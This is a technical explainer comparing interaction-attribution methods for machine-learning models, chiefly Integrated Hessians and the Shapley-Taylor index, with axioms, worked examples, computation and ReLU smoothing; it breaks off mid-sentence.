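The main-effect entry is a feature's attribution minus its entries with all other features. In one film review that Janizek and colleagues tested, the word "nonprofessional" has a negative main effect, but its positive interactions with the surrounding words outweigh it, so the word's attribution is positive. The IG score alone would show only this positive total.

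For an additive model, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, every off-diagonal entry is zero, and each diagonal entry equals that feature's contribution, fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ).

Butler and colleagues check the row sums on a fitted model. They draw 500 noisy samples from the function 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈ and fit a Gaussian process, a smooth regression model, to them. They compute the IG scores in three ways: directly, from the row sums of the Hessian formula, and from the row sums of a table made by applying IG twice numerically. With 100 points per integral, the three sets of scores are approximately equal. The off-diagonal entries also match the pairs that interact in the original function.

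Butler and colleagues treat IG as an operator, a rule that turns one function into another. Integrated Hessians applies two of these operators in succession, and applying more gives scores for triples and larger groups of features. Applying three to the same fitted model recovered the three-way products.

### What the axioms rule out

Janizek and colleagues justify the method partly with axioms that they think any interaction score should satisfy. Most carry over from the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues set for attributions. Each axiom rules out a particular kind of misleading score.

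Interaction sensitivity requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only two features, i and j, and the output changes, then Γᵢᵢ + Γⱼⱼ + 2Γᵢⱼ equals that change and every entry involving another feature is zero. Integrated Hessians satisfies this because each entry has its features' differences from the baseline, such as xᵢ − x′ᵢ, as factors, so any entry involving an unchanged feature is zero, and completeness makes the remaining entries sum to the change in output. The axiom excludes scores that vanish on flat regions. For example, a network that represents AND and has levelled off at (1, 1) has a zero Hessian there, although its output has risen from 0 to 1. The XOR network would not reveal the violation, because its output at (1, 1) is the same as at the baseline.

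Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same scores. Integrated Hessians satisfies this requirement because it depends only on derivatives of the function. Neural Interaction Detection, an older method, violates it. As Cui and colleagues describe it, this method looks for features that connect to the same unit in the first hidden layer with large weights. Adding a new first layer that passes every feature on unchanged leaves the function the same, but no unit in that layer combines two features, so the method would no longer detect interactions.

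By linearity, the table for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their tables. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, can therefore be explained by averaging their tables. Linearity excludes scores that take a square or an absolute value. For example, Janizek and colleagues describe the detection score of Tsang and colleagues as the square of the discrete interaction, so doubling a model's output quadruples the score.

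Symmetry preservation requires two features to interact in the same way with any other feature if the model treats them interchangeably and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. This prevents a method from favouring one of them arbitrarily. Janizek and colleagues state the condition as Γₖᵢ = Γₖⱼ for any feature k, but this is too broad because it can fail when k is i or j. In x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the two features are interchangeable, yet Γ₁₁ is 1 and Γ₁₂ is 0. The condition holds when k is a third feature. For the pair itself, the correct condition is Γᵢᵢ = Γⱼⱼ.

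A separate axiom, interaction symmetry, requires Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ. Integrated Hessians satisfies it when the second derivatives are continuous, because the Hessian is then symmetric. The axiom excludes direction-dependent scores such as those of DFIM.

These conditions do not uniquely determine the method. Shapley-based interaction scores also satisfy most of them, so the case for Integrated Hessians also depends on how it divides the output of particular functions.

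### The product and other small functions

For f = x₁x₂ with a zero baseline, the IG score of x₁ as a function of the input is x₁x₂/2. Applying IG to this function splits it equally again, so Γ₁₁ and Γ₁₂ are both x₁x₂/4. The same holds for the second row, and at (1, 1) all four entries are 1/4:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x₂ | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The integral formula gives the same values. The mixed partial is 1 everywhere and its total weight is 1/4, so the off-diagonal interaction is 1/4. On the diagonal, the second derivative is zero, but the first-order term remains. The slope in x₁ is x₂, which equals z on the line, so this term is the integral of −z ln z from 0 to 1, which is also 1/4.

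The pair's total, Γ₁₂ + Γ₂₁, is 1/2, while the discrete interaction is 1. The remaining 1/2 goes to the diagonal entries. A main-effect entry therefore does not measure the effect of switching on one feature alone, which is 0 here. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat this as a defect and propose a correction.

The table below gives the entries for other small functions, worked out in the same way.

| Function, at the all-ones input from a zero baseline | IG score of each feature | Each main-effect entry | Each interaction entry | Pair's total for x₁ and x₂ | Discrete interaction of x₁ and x₂ |
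|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ (AND) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ (OR) | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 | −1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ (XOR) | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −2 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 0 with x₃ off, 1 with x₃ on |

The first three functions have identical IG scores, but their tables differ. The interaction entries have the right signs, and the XOR formula has the same pattern of signs as the XOR network. For each of the four two-feature functions, the pair's total is half the discrete interaction.

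Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the general rule for products of powers, such as x₁²x₂. Let mᵢ be the exponent of feature i and M the sum of all the exponents. With a zero baseline, IG gives feature i the share mᵢ/M of the output. That score is the original product multiplied by a constant, so the second round simply multiplies it by mⱼ/M:

Γᵢⱼ = (mᵢ × mⱼ / M²) × value of the product

For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), the diagonal entries are 4/9 for x₁ and 1/9 for x₂, and both off-diagonal entries are 2/9. The feature with the larger exponent receives more attribution.

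This rule determines the method for every function that equals its Taylor series, since such a function is a sum of products of powers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Hessians is the only method that is linear, follows this rule and satisfies a continuity condition, which requires the scores of ever longer Taylor approximations to approach the scores of the function itself. Anyone who accepts linearity and continuity but objects to the scores must therefore object to how the method splits products of powers.

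### Expected Hessians

Like IG, Integrated Hessians depends on the baseline. If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, its row and column of Γ are zero. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so Γ₂₂ is 1 and the other three entries are 0.

Janizek and colleagues therefore also define Expected Hessians, which averages over many baselines in the same way as Expected Gradients. For two different features,

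EHᵢⱼ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′))]

On the diagonal,

EHᵢᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² × αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ² (x′ + αβ(x − x′))]

The expectation is over baselines x′ drawn from the data and over α and β, which are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each row of the table sums to its feature's Expected Gradients score, and the whole table sums to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. With a single baseline, the formula reduces to Integrated Hessians.

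If (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally likely baselines for x₁x₂, the entries at (1, 1) are the averages of the two tables above:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| x₂ | 1/8 | 5/8 |

The rows sum to 1/4 and 3/4, the Expected Gradients scores for the same example.

Janizek and colleagues describe this as applying Expected Gradients to itself, but their formula uses the same baseline in both rounds. Drawing a new baseline for the second round would generally give a different table. For the function x₁x₂, each off-diagonal entry would be lower by half the covariance of the two features across the baselines. The shared baseline is easier to interpret because it gives the average of ordinary Integrated Hessians tables.

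Many baselines are preferable when no single value represents missing information. Zero is not a neutral blood pressure, and if the average were the baseline, a patient with exactly average blood pressure would show no interactions involving it. Janizek and colleagues explain a model of heart disease using Expected Hessians, with the training set as baselines. In a synthetic test, they find that averaging over baselines detects interactions better than the single baselines they tried. For text, they use a single baseline, the vector that normally encodes padding, because it already represents the absence of a word.

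Averaging over baselines can also hide a strong interaction, because the product of the two features' changes can be positive for one baseline and negative for another. For x₁x₂ at (0, 0), the baselines (1, 1) and (1, −1) give interaction entries of 1/4 and −1/4, which average to zero. A reader who sees only the average cannot tell this model from one without interactions. Using a single baseline is a more direct way to explain how a patient differs from one particular reference patient.

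### Computing the scores

Exact integration is rarely possible for a neural network, so Janizek and colleagues replace the double integral by a sum over a grid of k values of α and m values of β:

Γᵢⱼ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × (1/km) × Σₗ Σₚ (l/k)(p/m) × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + (l/k)(p/m)(x − x′))

Here l runs from 1 to k and p from 1 to m. A similar sum approximates the first-order term on the diagonal. All km points lie on the straight line from the baseline to the input and are denser near the baseline.

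Expected Hessians uses random draws instead. Each draw takes one baseline x′ from the data and multiplies two uniform random numbers to get a position z on the line. The estimate is the average over k draws:

EHᵢⱼ(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × z × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + z(x − x′))

Completeness can be used to check either approximation. The exact entries sum to f(x) − f(x′), or, for Expected Hessians, to f(x) minus the average baseline output. The completeness gap is the difference between this target and the sum of the computed entries. If the gap is large, the approximation needs more points. Janizek and colleagues find that fewer than 300 points are enough to make the gap small, and often about 50 are, though larger models and inputs with more features generally need more.

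For the product x₁x₂ with k = m, the grid sum gives (1 + 1/k)²/4 for each entry, so the table sums to (1 + 1/k)² instead of 1. A 10 by 10 grid gives 1.21, an error of 21%, and a 17 by 17 grid, with 289 points, is still off by 12%. The error arises because the grid uses the right-hand end of each interval, where this function's slopes are largest. Using the midpoints, (l − 1/2)/k and (p − 1/2)/m, gives exactly 1/4 for each entry at any grid size. For a smooth model, switching to midpoints can therefore reduce the error with less computation than adding points.

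A small gap is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate table, because errors in different entries can cancel. Comparing each row sum with a separately computed IG score is stricter, since it replaces one check with d checks, but a wrong table can still pass. At (1, 1) in the XOR network, the output change and both IG scores are zero, so a table of four zeros passes all these checks despite missing the interaction. It is safer to also repeat the calculation with more points and confirm that the individual entries no longer change.

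## Integrated Hessians and the Shapley-Taylor index compared

For the product x₁x₂ at the all-ones input, Integrated Hessians assigns a total of 1/2 to the pair and the other half of the output to the diagonal terms, which represent main effects. The Shapley-Taylor index, which extends the Shapley value to groups of features, assigns the whole output of 1 to the pair. Both methods satisfy completeness, so their attributions sum to the same total, but only Integrated Hessians includes part of the interaction in the main effects.

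### Switching features on in random order

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) treats every feature as on or off. The model becomes a function F of the set of features that are on, with F(∅) the output at the baseline. The index has an order k, the size of the largest group that receives a score. At order 2, the score of a single feature i is F({i}) − F(∅), the effect of switching on that feature alone.

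The Shapley-Taylor index scores a pair of features, i and j, by averaging over all the orders in which the features can be switched on one at a time. For each order, it takes the set T of features that come on before both i and j, and computes the discrete interaction of i and j with T on and all the other features off.

With three features, x₃ comes before both x₁ and x₂ in one third of the orders. The score of the pair x₁ and x₂ is therefore 2/3 of their discrete interaction when x₃ is off plus 1/3 of their discrete interaction when x₃ is on. For x₁x₂x₃ at the all-ones input, those interactions are 0 and 1, so the score is 1/3. The scores of the three pairs add up to 1, and each single feature scores 0.

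For d features the closed form is

STᵢⱼ = Σ_T [2 × t! × (d − t − 1)! / d!] × (discrete interaction of i and j with T on)

The sum runs over all sets T that contain neither i nor j, and t is the size of T. The factor in brackets is the share of orders in which T is the set of features already on when the first of i and j is turned on. In these orders, the t features of T come first in any order, then either i or j, then the remaining d − t − 1 features in any order.

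How to turn a feature "off" is a separate choice. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways: replacing absent features with a fixed baseline, averaging over reference inputs, and averaging over inputs that match the present features. The two kinds of averaging give the same F only when the features are independent. A comparison with Integrated Hessians requires the fixed baseline because Integrated Hessians uses one.

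The closed form has 2^(d−2) terms per pair, too many to compute for a long sentence. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore used IG to select a few influential words and applied the formula to those. This selection can miss interactions, a risk they do not discuss. In the XOR network at (1, 1), both IG scores are zero, so the selection would discard the only two features that interact. Sampling random orders avoids this problem but adds some noise.

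Dhamdhere and colleagues tried the Shapley-Taylor index on a hundred film reviews, scored by a convolutional sentiment model. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction that captures the negation equals 0.778 of the total change in output. In a random forest that predicts house prices, most of the influential pairs were substitutes, so when the predicted price was below average, the main effects were negative and the pair scores were positive. They think correlation between the features causes this.

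### The interaction distribution axiom

Completeness, linearity, symmetry and a rule for features without interactions determine the Shapley value uniquely, but they do not determine a unique score for pairs, so Dhamdhere and colleagues add another axiom, interaction distribution. It concerns functions that equal a constant when every feature in some group is on and 0 otherwise, such as a logical AND. An index of order k must give zero to any smaller group inside the AND unless that group has k features. At order 2, a single feature therefore gets no credit for an AND of two or more features.

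The uniqueness proof uses the fact that every function of on-off features is a weighted sum of such ANDs. By linearity, the proof only has to determine the scores for one AND. Features outside it score zero, and so do single features inside it. By symmetry, all pairs inside the AND have the same score, and by completeness, those scores sum to c. Each of the s(s − 1)/2 pairs in an AND of s features therefore scores 2c/(s(s − 1)).

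Pair scores thus contain higher-order effects as well as pairwise ones. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge this and note that raising k reduces the mixing but lengthens the explanation.

The Shapley interaction index, an older method, weights the sets T differently. It treats i and j as one fused feature and averages over random orders of that feature and the others. With three features, x₃ precedes the fused pair in half of the orders, so each pair in x₁x₂x₃ scores 1/2. The three pairs add up to 3/2, although the output changes by only 1. For a product of n features, the pairs sum to n/2, which is five times the output when n is ten.

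One could restore completeness by subtracting half of a feature's pair scores from its Shapley value and calling the remainder its main effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues try this on x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where one would expect each main effect to be 1. The Shapley value is 1 + c/3 and half the sum of the feature's two pair scores is c/2, so the main effect is 1 − c/6. They report 1 − c/3 because of an arithmetic slip. Their objection still holds, because the main effect becomes negative once c exceeds 6.

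A majority vote among three features shows a worse problem. The output is 1 when at least two features are on, so turning on one feature alone has no effect. The discrete interaction of any pair is 1 when the third feature is off and −1 when it is on. The older index weights these two values equally and gives every pair 0. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so the three pairs together account for the whole output.

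### The Taylor series behind the name

The Shapley-Taylor index can also be written as an integral of second derivatives, which allows a direct comparison with Integrated Hessians. F has values only for features that are fully on or fully off, so the first step is to fill in the values between. Let each feature i come on independently with probability pᵢ. The expected output is the multilinear extension of F:

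f̃(p) = Σ_S F(S) × Π_{i in S} pᵢ × Π_{i not in S} (1 − pᵢ)

Now give every feature the same probability t and write g(t) for f̃(t, …, t). Then g(0) is the output at the baseline and g(1) the output at the input. Taylor's theorem with an integral remainder gives

g(1) − g(0) = g′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) × g″(t) dt

The term g′(0) is the sum of the slopes of f̃ in each pᵢ at the baseline. Since f̃ is linear in each pᵢ, the slope in pᵢ equals F({i}) − F(∅), which is feature i's Shapley-Taylor score.

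The linearity also makes every pure second derivative of f̃ zero, so g″(t) contains only mixed partials. Each pair appears twice, once as ij and once as ji. The part of the remainder that belongs to the pair is therefore

STᵢⱼ = ∫₀¹ 2(1 − t) × ∂²f̃/∂pᵢ∂pⱼ (t, …, t) dt

The weight 2(1 − t) comes from the random orders. If each feature turns on at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, the first of i and j turns on at time t with density 2(1 − t). Each other feature is already on by then with probability t, and the mixed partial of f̃ at (t, …, t) is the expected discrete interaction of i and j under those conditions.

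### Two weights on the same line

Suppose that the model itself is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed, as x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ are. With a zero baseline and an all-ones input, f̃ is then the same function as f, and both methods integrate the same mixed partial along the same line. Write h(z) for that mixed partial. The single-integral form of Integrated Hessians gives the comparison

pair's total in Integrated Hessians = ∫₀¹ (−2z ln z) × h(z) dz

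Shapley-Taylor score = ∫₀¹ 2(1 − z) × h(z) dz

Close to the input, the two weights are nearly equal. At z = 0.9, the Integrated Hessians weight is 0.19 and the Shapley-Taylor weight is 0.20. They differ widely close to the baseline, where they are 0.46 and 1.8 at z = 0.1. The Integrated Hessians weight integrates to 1/2 and the Shapley-Taylor weight to 1. These are also the scores for x₁x₂, because h is 1 everywhere. For x₁x₂x₃, h(z) = z and the scores are 2/9 and 1/3.

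The missing part goes to the main effects, and one can trace exactly how. In a function of this kind, the pure second derivatives are zero, so feature i's main-effect entry is its slope averaged with the weight −ln z. A mixed partial at a point w on the line raises the slope at every later point. The total weight of those later points is

∫_w^1 (−ln z) dz = 1 − w + w ln w

So the mixed partial at w has weight 1 − w + w ln w in the main effects of both feature i and feature j. These add up to 2(1 − w) + 2w ln w, which is the difference between the two methods' interaction weights. In these functions, an Integrated Hessians main effect therefore equals the single-feature Shapley-Taylor score plus a share of each of the feature's interactions.

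Integrated Hessians assigns a smaller share of the output to main effects as more features take part. For a product of n features at the all-ones input, it gives each pair 2/n², while Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 2/(n(n − 1)). The main effects, on the diagonal of Integrated Hessians, make up the remaining 1/n of the output, which is half for a two-way product and a tenth for a ten-way product.

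For other functions the methods differ in more than the weight, because Shapley-Taylor uses only the function's values at the corners of the box between baseline and input. Each method can miss an interaction that the other detects. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Hessians gives the pair 0, while Shapley-Taylor gives it 1. For sin(2πx₁)·x₂ at (1, 1), the function is zero at all four corners, so every Shapley-Taylor score is zero, while Integrated Hessians gives the pair a total of about −0.78. More random orders or a finer grid would not remove these differences, since each method would converge to its own value.

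Shapley-Taylor benefits from using the corners for the hinge max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5). It needs four outputs and no derivatives, and it gives the pair the entire output of 1/2.

### Interactions that leak into main effects

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn object to the values Integrated Hessians puts on the diagonal. Their argument starts from pure interactions, which are functions that depend on every feature in a group and on no others, and are zero whenever any feature in the group is at its baseline value. Any function can be written in exactly one way as a constant plus a sum of pure interactions, with at most one for each group. For a + b·x₁² + c·sin x₂ + d·x₁x₂² with a zero baseline, the pure interaction of the pair is d·x₁x₂², while b·x₁² and c·sin x₂ belong to the single features. In general, a pair's pure interaction is its discrete interaction with all other features at their baseline values.

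An order-2 method scores groups of one and two features, so it can assign each component of those sizes entirely to its own group. Only larger components need a rule for dividing them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's baseline test for interactions requires a method of order k to give a pure interaction of at most k features entirely to its own group. Interaction distribution is a stronger requirement because it also forbids giving any part of a larger component to groups of fewer than k features.

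Integrated Hessians fails the baseline test. For a product of powers, it gives feature i alone the share mᵢ²/M², where mᵢ is the feature's exponent and M is the sum of all the exponents, so every feature in the product receives a main effect. For example, the majority vote of three features equals x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃ on inputs of 0 and 1. Integrated Hessians gives each feature a main effect of 5/18 and each pair a total of 1/18. Main effects therefore make up five sixths of the output, even though no single feature can change the output from its baseline value.

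Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's remedy, augmented Integrated Hessians, first removes from the function all components that depend on only one or two features and assigns each to the feature or pair it depends on. It then applies Integrated Hessians to what remains and adds the two sets of scores. For the product x₁x₂, the pair now receives 1 and each feature receives 0.

However, the repair does not extend beyond pairs. The function x₁x₂x₃ has no component of one or two features, so the augmented scores are the same as the original ones, 2/9 for each pair and 1/9 for each feature. For the majority polynomial, the three pair components contribute 1 each and the remainder is −2x₁x₂x₃, so the augmented scores are 1 − 4/9 = 5/9 for each pair and −2/9 for each feature. These negative main effects are hardly an improvement on positive ones, since a vote can never lower the output. Removing the pair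 components also requires a separate calculation for every pair with all other features at the baseline, or 4,950 calculations for 100 features.

### Sum of Powers

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also propose Sum of Powers, a gradient-based counterpart of Shapley-Taylor, because methods that only switch features on or off ignore the form of an interaction. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2) with a zero baseline, the Shapley value gives each feature half of the output, while IG gives x₁ 100/101 of it. They find IG's answer "much more equitable". This preference is open to dispute. The features are equally necessary, since setting either to its baseline makes the output zero, and the exponent matters only if one cares how the output grew between the baseline and the input.

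Like Shapley-Taylor, Sum of Powers gives single features only their effects alone and gives everything else to groups of size k. At order 2, a product of powers of two features goes entirely to the pair. If s features take part and s is greater than 2, each pair receives the share

(mᵢ + mⱼ) / ((s − 1) × M)

For x₁x₂x₃ this is 2/(2 × 3) = 1/3, the same as the Shapley-Taylor score. The methods give different scores when the exponents differ. For x₁²x₂x₃ at the all-ones input, the two pairs that contain x₁ score 3/8 each and the pair of x₂ and x₃ scores 1/4, while Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3.

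For general functions, the order-2 method first computes the IG score of feature i as a function of the input. It then holds feature i at its input value and computes the Shapley value of feature j in that function. The pair's score is this value plus the one obtained with i and j exchanged. The method therefore combines the computational demands of IG and Shapley values.

### What the rows add up to

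One argument for including the diagonal entries is that each row then sums to the feature's IG score, as Janizek and colleagues show. A user who already has IG scores can therefore break each one down without changing it.

Similarly, if each pair's Shapley-Taylor score is split equally between its two features, each row sums to that feature's Shapley value. For an AND of s features with output 1, each feature belongs to s − 1 pairs, and each pair scores 2/(s(s − 1)). The feature gets half of each score, so its row sums to (s − 1) × 1/(s(s − 1)) = 1/s, which is its Shapley value. Linearity extends the result to all other functions.

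The function x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) shows why no table can combine the advantages of both methods. Its IG scores are 2/3 and 1/3. It is also a pure interaction of two features, so a table that passes the baseline test has zeros on the diagonal:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | a |
| x₂ | b | 0 |

If the diagonal is empty, the rows sum to the IG scores only when a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, but the table is symmetric only when a = b. Integrated Hessians resolves this conflict by filling the diagonal. Shapley-Taylor keeps the diagonal empty and has a = b = 1/2, so its rows sum to the Shapley values instead.

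Giving up symmetry also works, and the definition of Sum of Powers already contains an asymmetric table. Before the final addition, its two numbers for this function are 2/3 and 1/3. In general, by the completeness of the Shapley value, the numbers for feature i sum over all j to its IG score minus its effect alone. Once that effect is added, each row sums to the feature's IG score and pure pairwise interactions stay off the diagonal, but the interaction of i with j can differ from that of j with i.

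Sarpong and Commey remark that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Here, the choice can be based on the user's purpose. Integrated Hessians suits a user who wants to know how other features contributed to a feature's IG score. It is a poor choice for finding out what a feature does alone, because it can assign a large main effect to a feature that does nothing alone. Shapley-Taylor measures what a feature does alone directly.

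### Faith-Shap

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, replace interaction distribution with a requirement of good fit. Their scores are the coefficients of the function of single features and pairs that best approximates F over all on-off settings, by weighted least squares, with an exact match at the baseline and the input. They criticise Shapley-Taylor for judging a single feature only by what it does alone. In their example, 11 people work on a task where one person alone yields nothing and a group of two or more yields its number of members minus 0.2 for each pair in it. The full team yields 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0, so all Shapley-Taylor scores are zero. Faith-Shap describes the team much better, giving each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191. But on x₁x₂x₃, Faith-Shap gives each pair 1/2 and each feature −1/6, a negative score for features that never lower the output. Its approximation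 is off by 1/6 at each of the six settings other than the baseline and the input. Shapley-Taylor is exact at the three settings with one feature on but off by 1/3 at the three with two on, so its total squared error is twice as large.

The table collects the order-2 scores at the all-ones input with a zero baseline. A pair's score includes both interaction entries.

| Method | x₁x₂: each feature, pair | x₁²x₂: x₁, x₂, pair | x₁x₂x₃: each feature, each pair |
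|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1/4, 1/2 | 4/9, 1/9, 4/9 | 1/9, 2/9 |
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/9, 2/9 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1/3 |
| Sum of Powers | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −1/6, 1/2 |

### Groups of three or more features

Shapley-Taylor extends to any order k. Groups of up to k features receive their pure interactions, and groups of exactly k also share the interactions of larger groups. Integrated Hessians extends to higher orders by applying IG more times. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take every sequence of k features, apply IG once for each feature in the sequence, and add up the results for all sequences that contain the same set of features. At order 3, the score for the pair x₁ and x₂ is the sum of the results for six sequences: 112, 121, 122, 211, 212 and 221.

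For a product of powers, a group's share of the output is the probability that k random draws select exactly the features in that group. The draws are made with replacement, and each picks feature i with probability mᵢ/M. For x₁x₂, the pair's share is the probability of drawing both features at least once, which is 1/2 at order 2, 3/4 at order 3 and 7/8 at order 4. The rest goes to the main effects, whose share shrinks as the order rises but never reaches zero.

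For x₁x₂x₃ at order 3, there are 27 equally likely sequences. Six contain all three features, so the triple receives only 2/9 of the output, even though the function is a pure three-way interaction. Each pair also receives 2/9, and each single feature receives 1/27. Shapley-Taylor and the augmented method both give the triple the whole output at this order.

The weights on the line follow the same pattern for larger groups as for pairs. Repeating the substitution z = αβ with one more variable each round shows that Integrated Hessians gives a group of k distinct features the weight k(−z ln z)^(k−1) on its mixed partial of order k. The Shapley-Taylor index gives it the weight k(1 − t)^(k−1). At order 3, the two weights integrate to 2/9 and 1, matching the scores of the triple.

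Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's uniqueness result for Integrated Hessians also holds at every order, and similar results hold for the augmented version and Sum of Powers. Each method is the only linear one that meets the continuity condition and follows its own rule for products of powers, so uniqueness is not a reason to prefer one over the others.

Its scope is also narrower than Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest. They apply it to all analytic functions, including networks with sigmoid activations, and assume that the Taylor series at the baseline converges over the whole range of inputs. This is not true of every analytic function. For example, the Taylor series of the sigmoid around 0 converges only between −π and π, and outside that range adding terms makes the approximation worse. This proof of uniqueness therefore does not cover such a network, although the formula of Integrated Hessians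 still applies to it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's recursion had already extended Integrated Hessians to all orders, but Butler and colleagues do not cite it in their general theory of higher-order attribution, which also rests on repeated IG. In this theory, a third-order explanation is a three-dimensional array with a separate entry for each ordered triple of features. Summing over one index gives the second-order table, and summing over another gives the IG scores. For x₁x₂x₃, three entries of 1/27 add up to 1/9, and three entries of 1/9 add up to 1/3. Butler and colleagues concede that the difference between the entries 112 and 122 is hard to interpret, and suggest adding such entries together for display.

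They also draw the second-order table as a graph, with features as nodes and interactions as edges. For a six-feature model of Taipei house prices, they compared the graphs of three randomly chosen houses. The houses had different IG scores but similar graphs, in which distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act together. The example shows how the graphs can be used but doesn't test the scores, because it covers only three houses and there are no known interactions to compare against.

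## ReLU networks and the SoftPlus replacement

In a ReLU network, second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so Integrated Hessians gives every pair of features an interaction of zero, even when the features interact strongly. Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing each ReLU with a smooth function, SoftPlus, before they compute the scores. The scores then depend on the amount of smoothing, and in some networks they do not converge as the smoothing is reduced.

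### Where a ReLU network keeps its interactions

Each ReLU unit, max(0, u), passes its weighted sum u along unchanged when u is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network is a chain of weighted sums, so its output is a linear function of the input. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a finite set of flat-sided regions with a linear function on each. The gradient is constant inside a region, so all second derivatives are zero there. The second derivatives fail to exist only at the boundaries between regions, which have no volume, so a typical input never lies on one.

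A ReLU network's gradient changes from one linear region to the next, and the interactions come from those changes. For example, the hinge max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) equals 1/2 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three on-off settings, so its discrete interaction of 1/2 comes entirely from crossing the kink. Deep Feature Interaction Maps can detect this interaction because it uses finite changes, which can cross the kink.

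A zero Hessian is therefore not evidence that a network is additive. With enough units, a ReLU network can approximate the product x₁x₂ on the unit square to any accuracy. Their outputs are then nearly identical, but the product's mixed partial derivative is 1 everywhere, while the network's is 0 almost everywhere.

Explaining a class probability instead of the raw score does produce a non-zero Hessian, because the function that converts scores to probabilities is curved. This is less useful than it sounds. For a two-class model with probability σ(f), where σ is the sigmoid, the mixed partial inside a linear region is

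σ″(f) × ∂f/∂xᵢ × ∂f/∂xⱼ

This is the curvature of the sigmoid times the two slopes, so it doesn't capture the kinks. It would be non-zero even if f were a plain weighted sum. Torop and colleagues add that smoothing is still necessary for raw class scores, internal units and regression outputs.

### The hinge under Integrated Hessians

The worked examples from here on are calculations made here and do not come from the papers cited.

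On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the hinge has slope 0 in each feature up to z = 3/4 and slope 1 afterwards. If one sets the second derivatives in the formula to zero, both interaction entries are 0 and only the first-order term on the diagonal remains:

Γ₁₁ = ∫_{3/4}^1 (−ln z) dz ≈ 0.034

The same holds for Γ₂₂, so the table sums to 0.068. The output changes by 0.5, so 86% of the change is missing and completeness fails.

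The definition of Integrated Hessians, IG applied to IG, gives a different answer. Take an input whose sum s = x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5. The line from the baseline reaches the kink after a fraction 1.5/s of its length, and the slope is 1 on the rest, so

IG₁(x) = x₁ × (1 − 1.5/s)

Below the kink, IG₁ is 0. The second round of IG needs the derivative of this function in x₂, which is 1.5x₁/s². At a fraction β of the way to (1, 1), x₁ is β and s is 2β, so the derivative equals 0.375/β beyond β = 3/4 and 0 before it. The interaction entry is

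Γ₁₂ = ∫_{3/4}^1 0.375/β dβ = 0.375 × ln(4/3) ≈ 0.108

The derivative of IG₁ in x₁ is 1 − 0.375/β on the same stretch, which gives the main-effect entry:

Γ₁₁ = ∫_{3/4}^1 (1 − 0.375/β) dβ ≈ 0.142

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.142 | 0.108 |
| x₂ | 0.108 | 0.142 |

Each row sums to the IG score of 0.25 and the whole table sums to 0.5, so the definition works for the hinge. The error comes from a later step in the derivation, which moves the derivative inside the integral. Raising x₂ makes the line reach the kink sooner, so the function is steep over a larger share of the line and IG₁ rises. Inside the integral, the derivative acts on the slope at each fixed fraction of the way along the line. That slope doesn't change except at the kink, so the calculation leaves out the effect of the kink's movement. Leibniz's rule doesn't cover this case because it requires a continuous first derivative.

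In a ReLU network, the derivative of IGᵢ with respect to another feature can be nonzero. For the hinge at (1, 1), it is 0.375. *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (2022) includes a mistaken proof, in an appendix, that this derivative is always zero.

The calculation extends to any ReLU network, provided that the line crosses each kink at an angle and never crosses two at the same point. At a kink, the gradient jumps. Let pᵢ be the jump in the slope of feature i, multiplied by the feature's change xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A kink at a fraction z of the line then adds to Γᵢⱼ the amount

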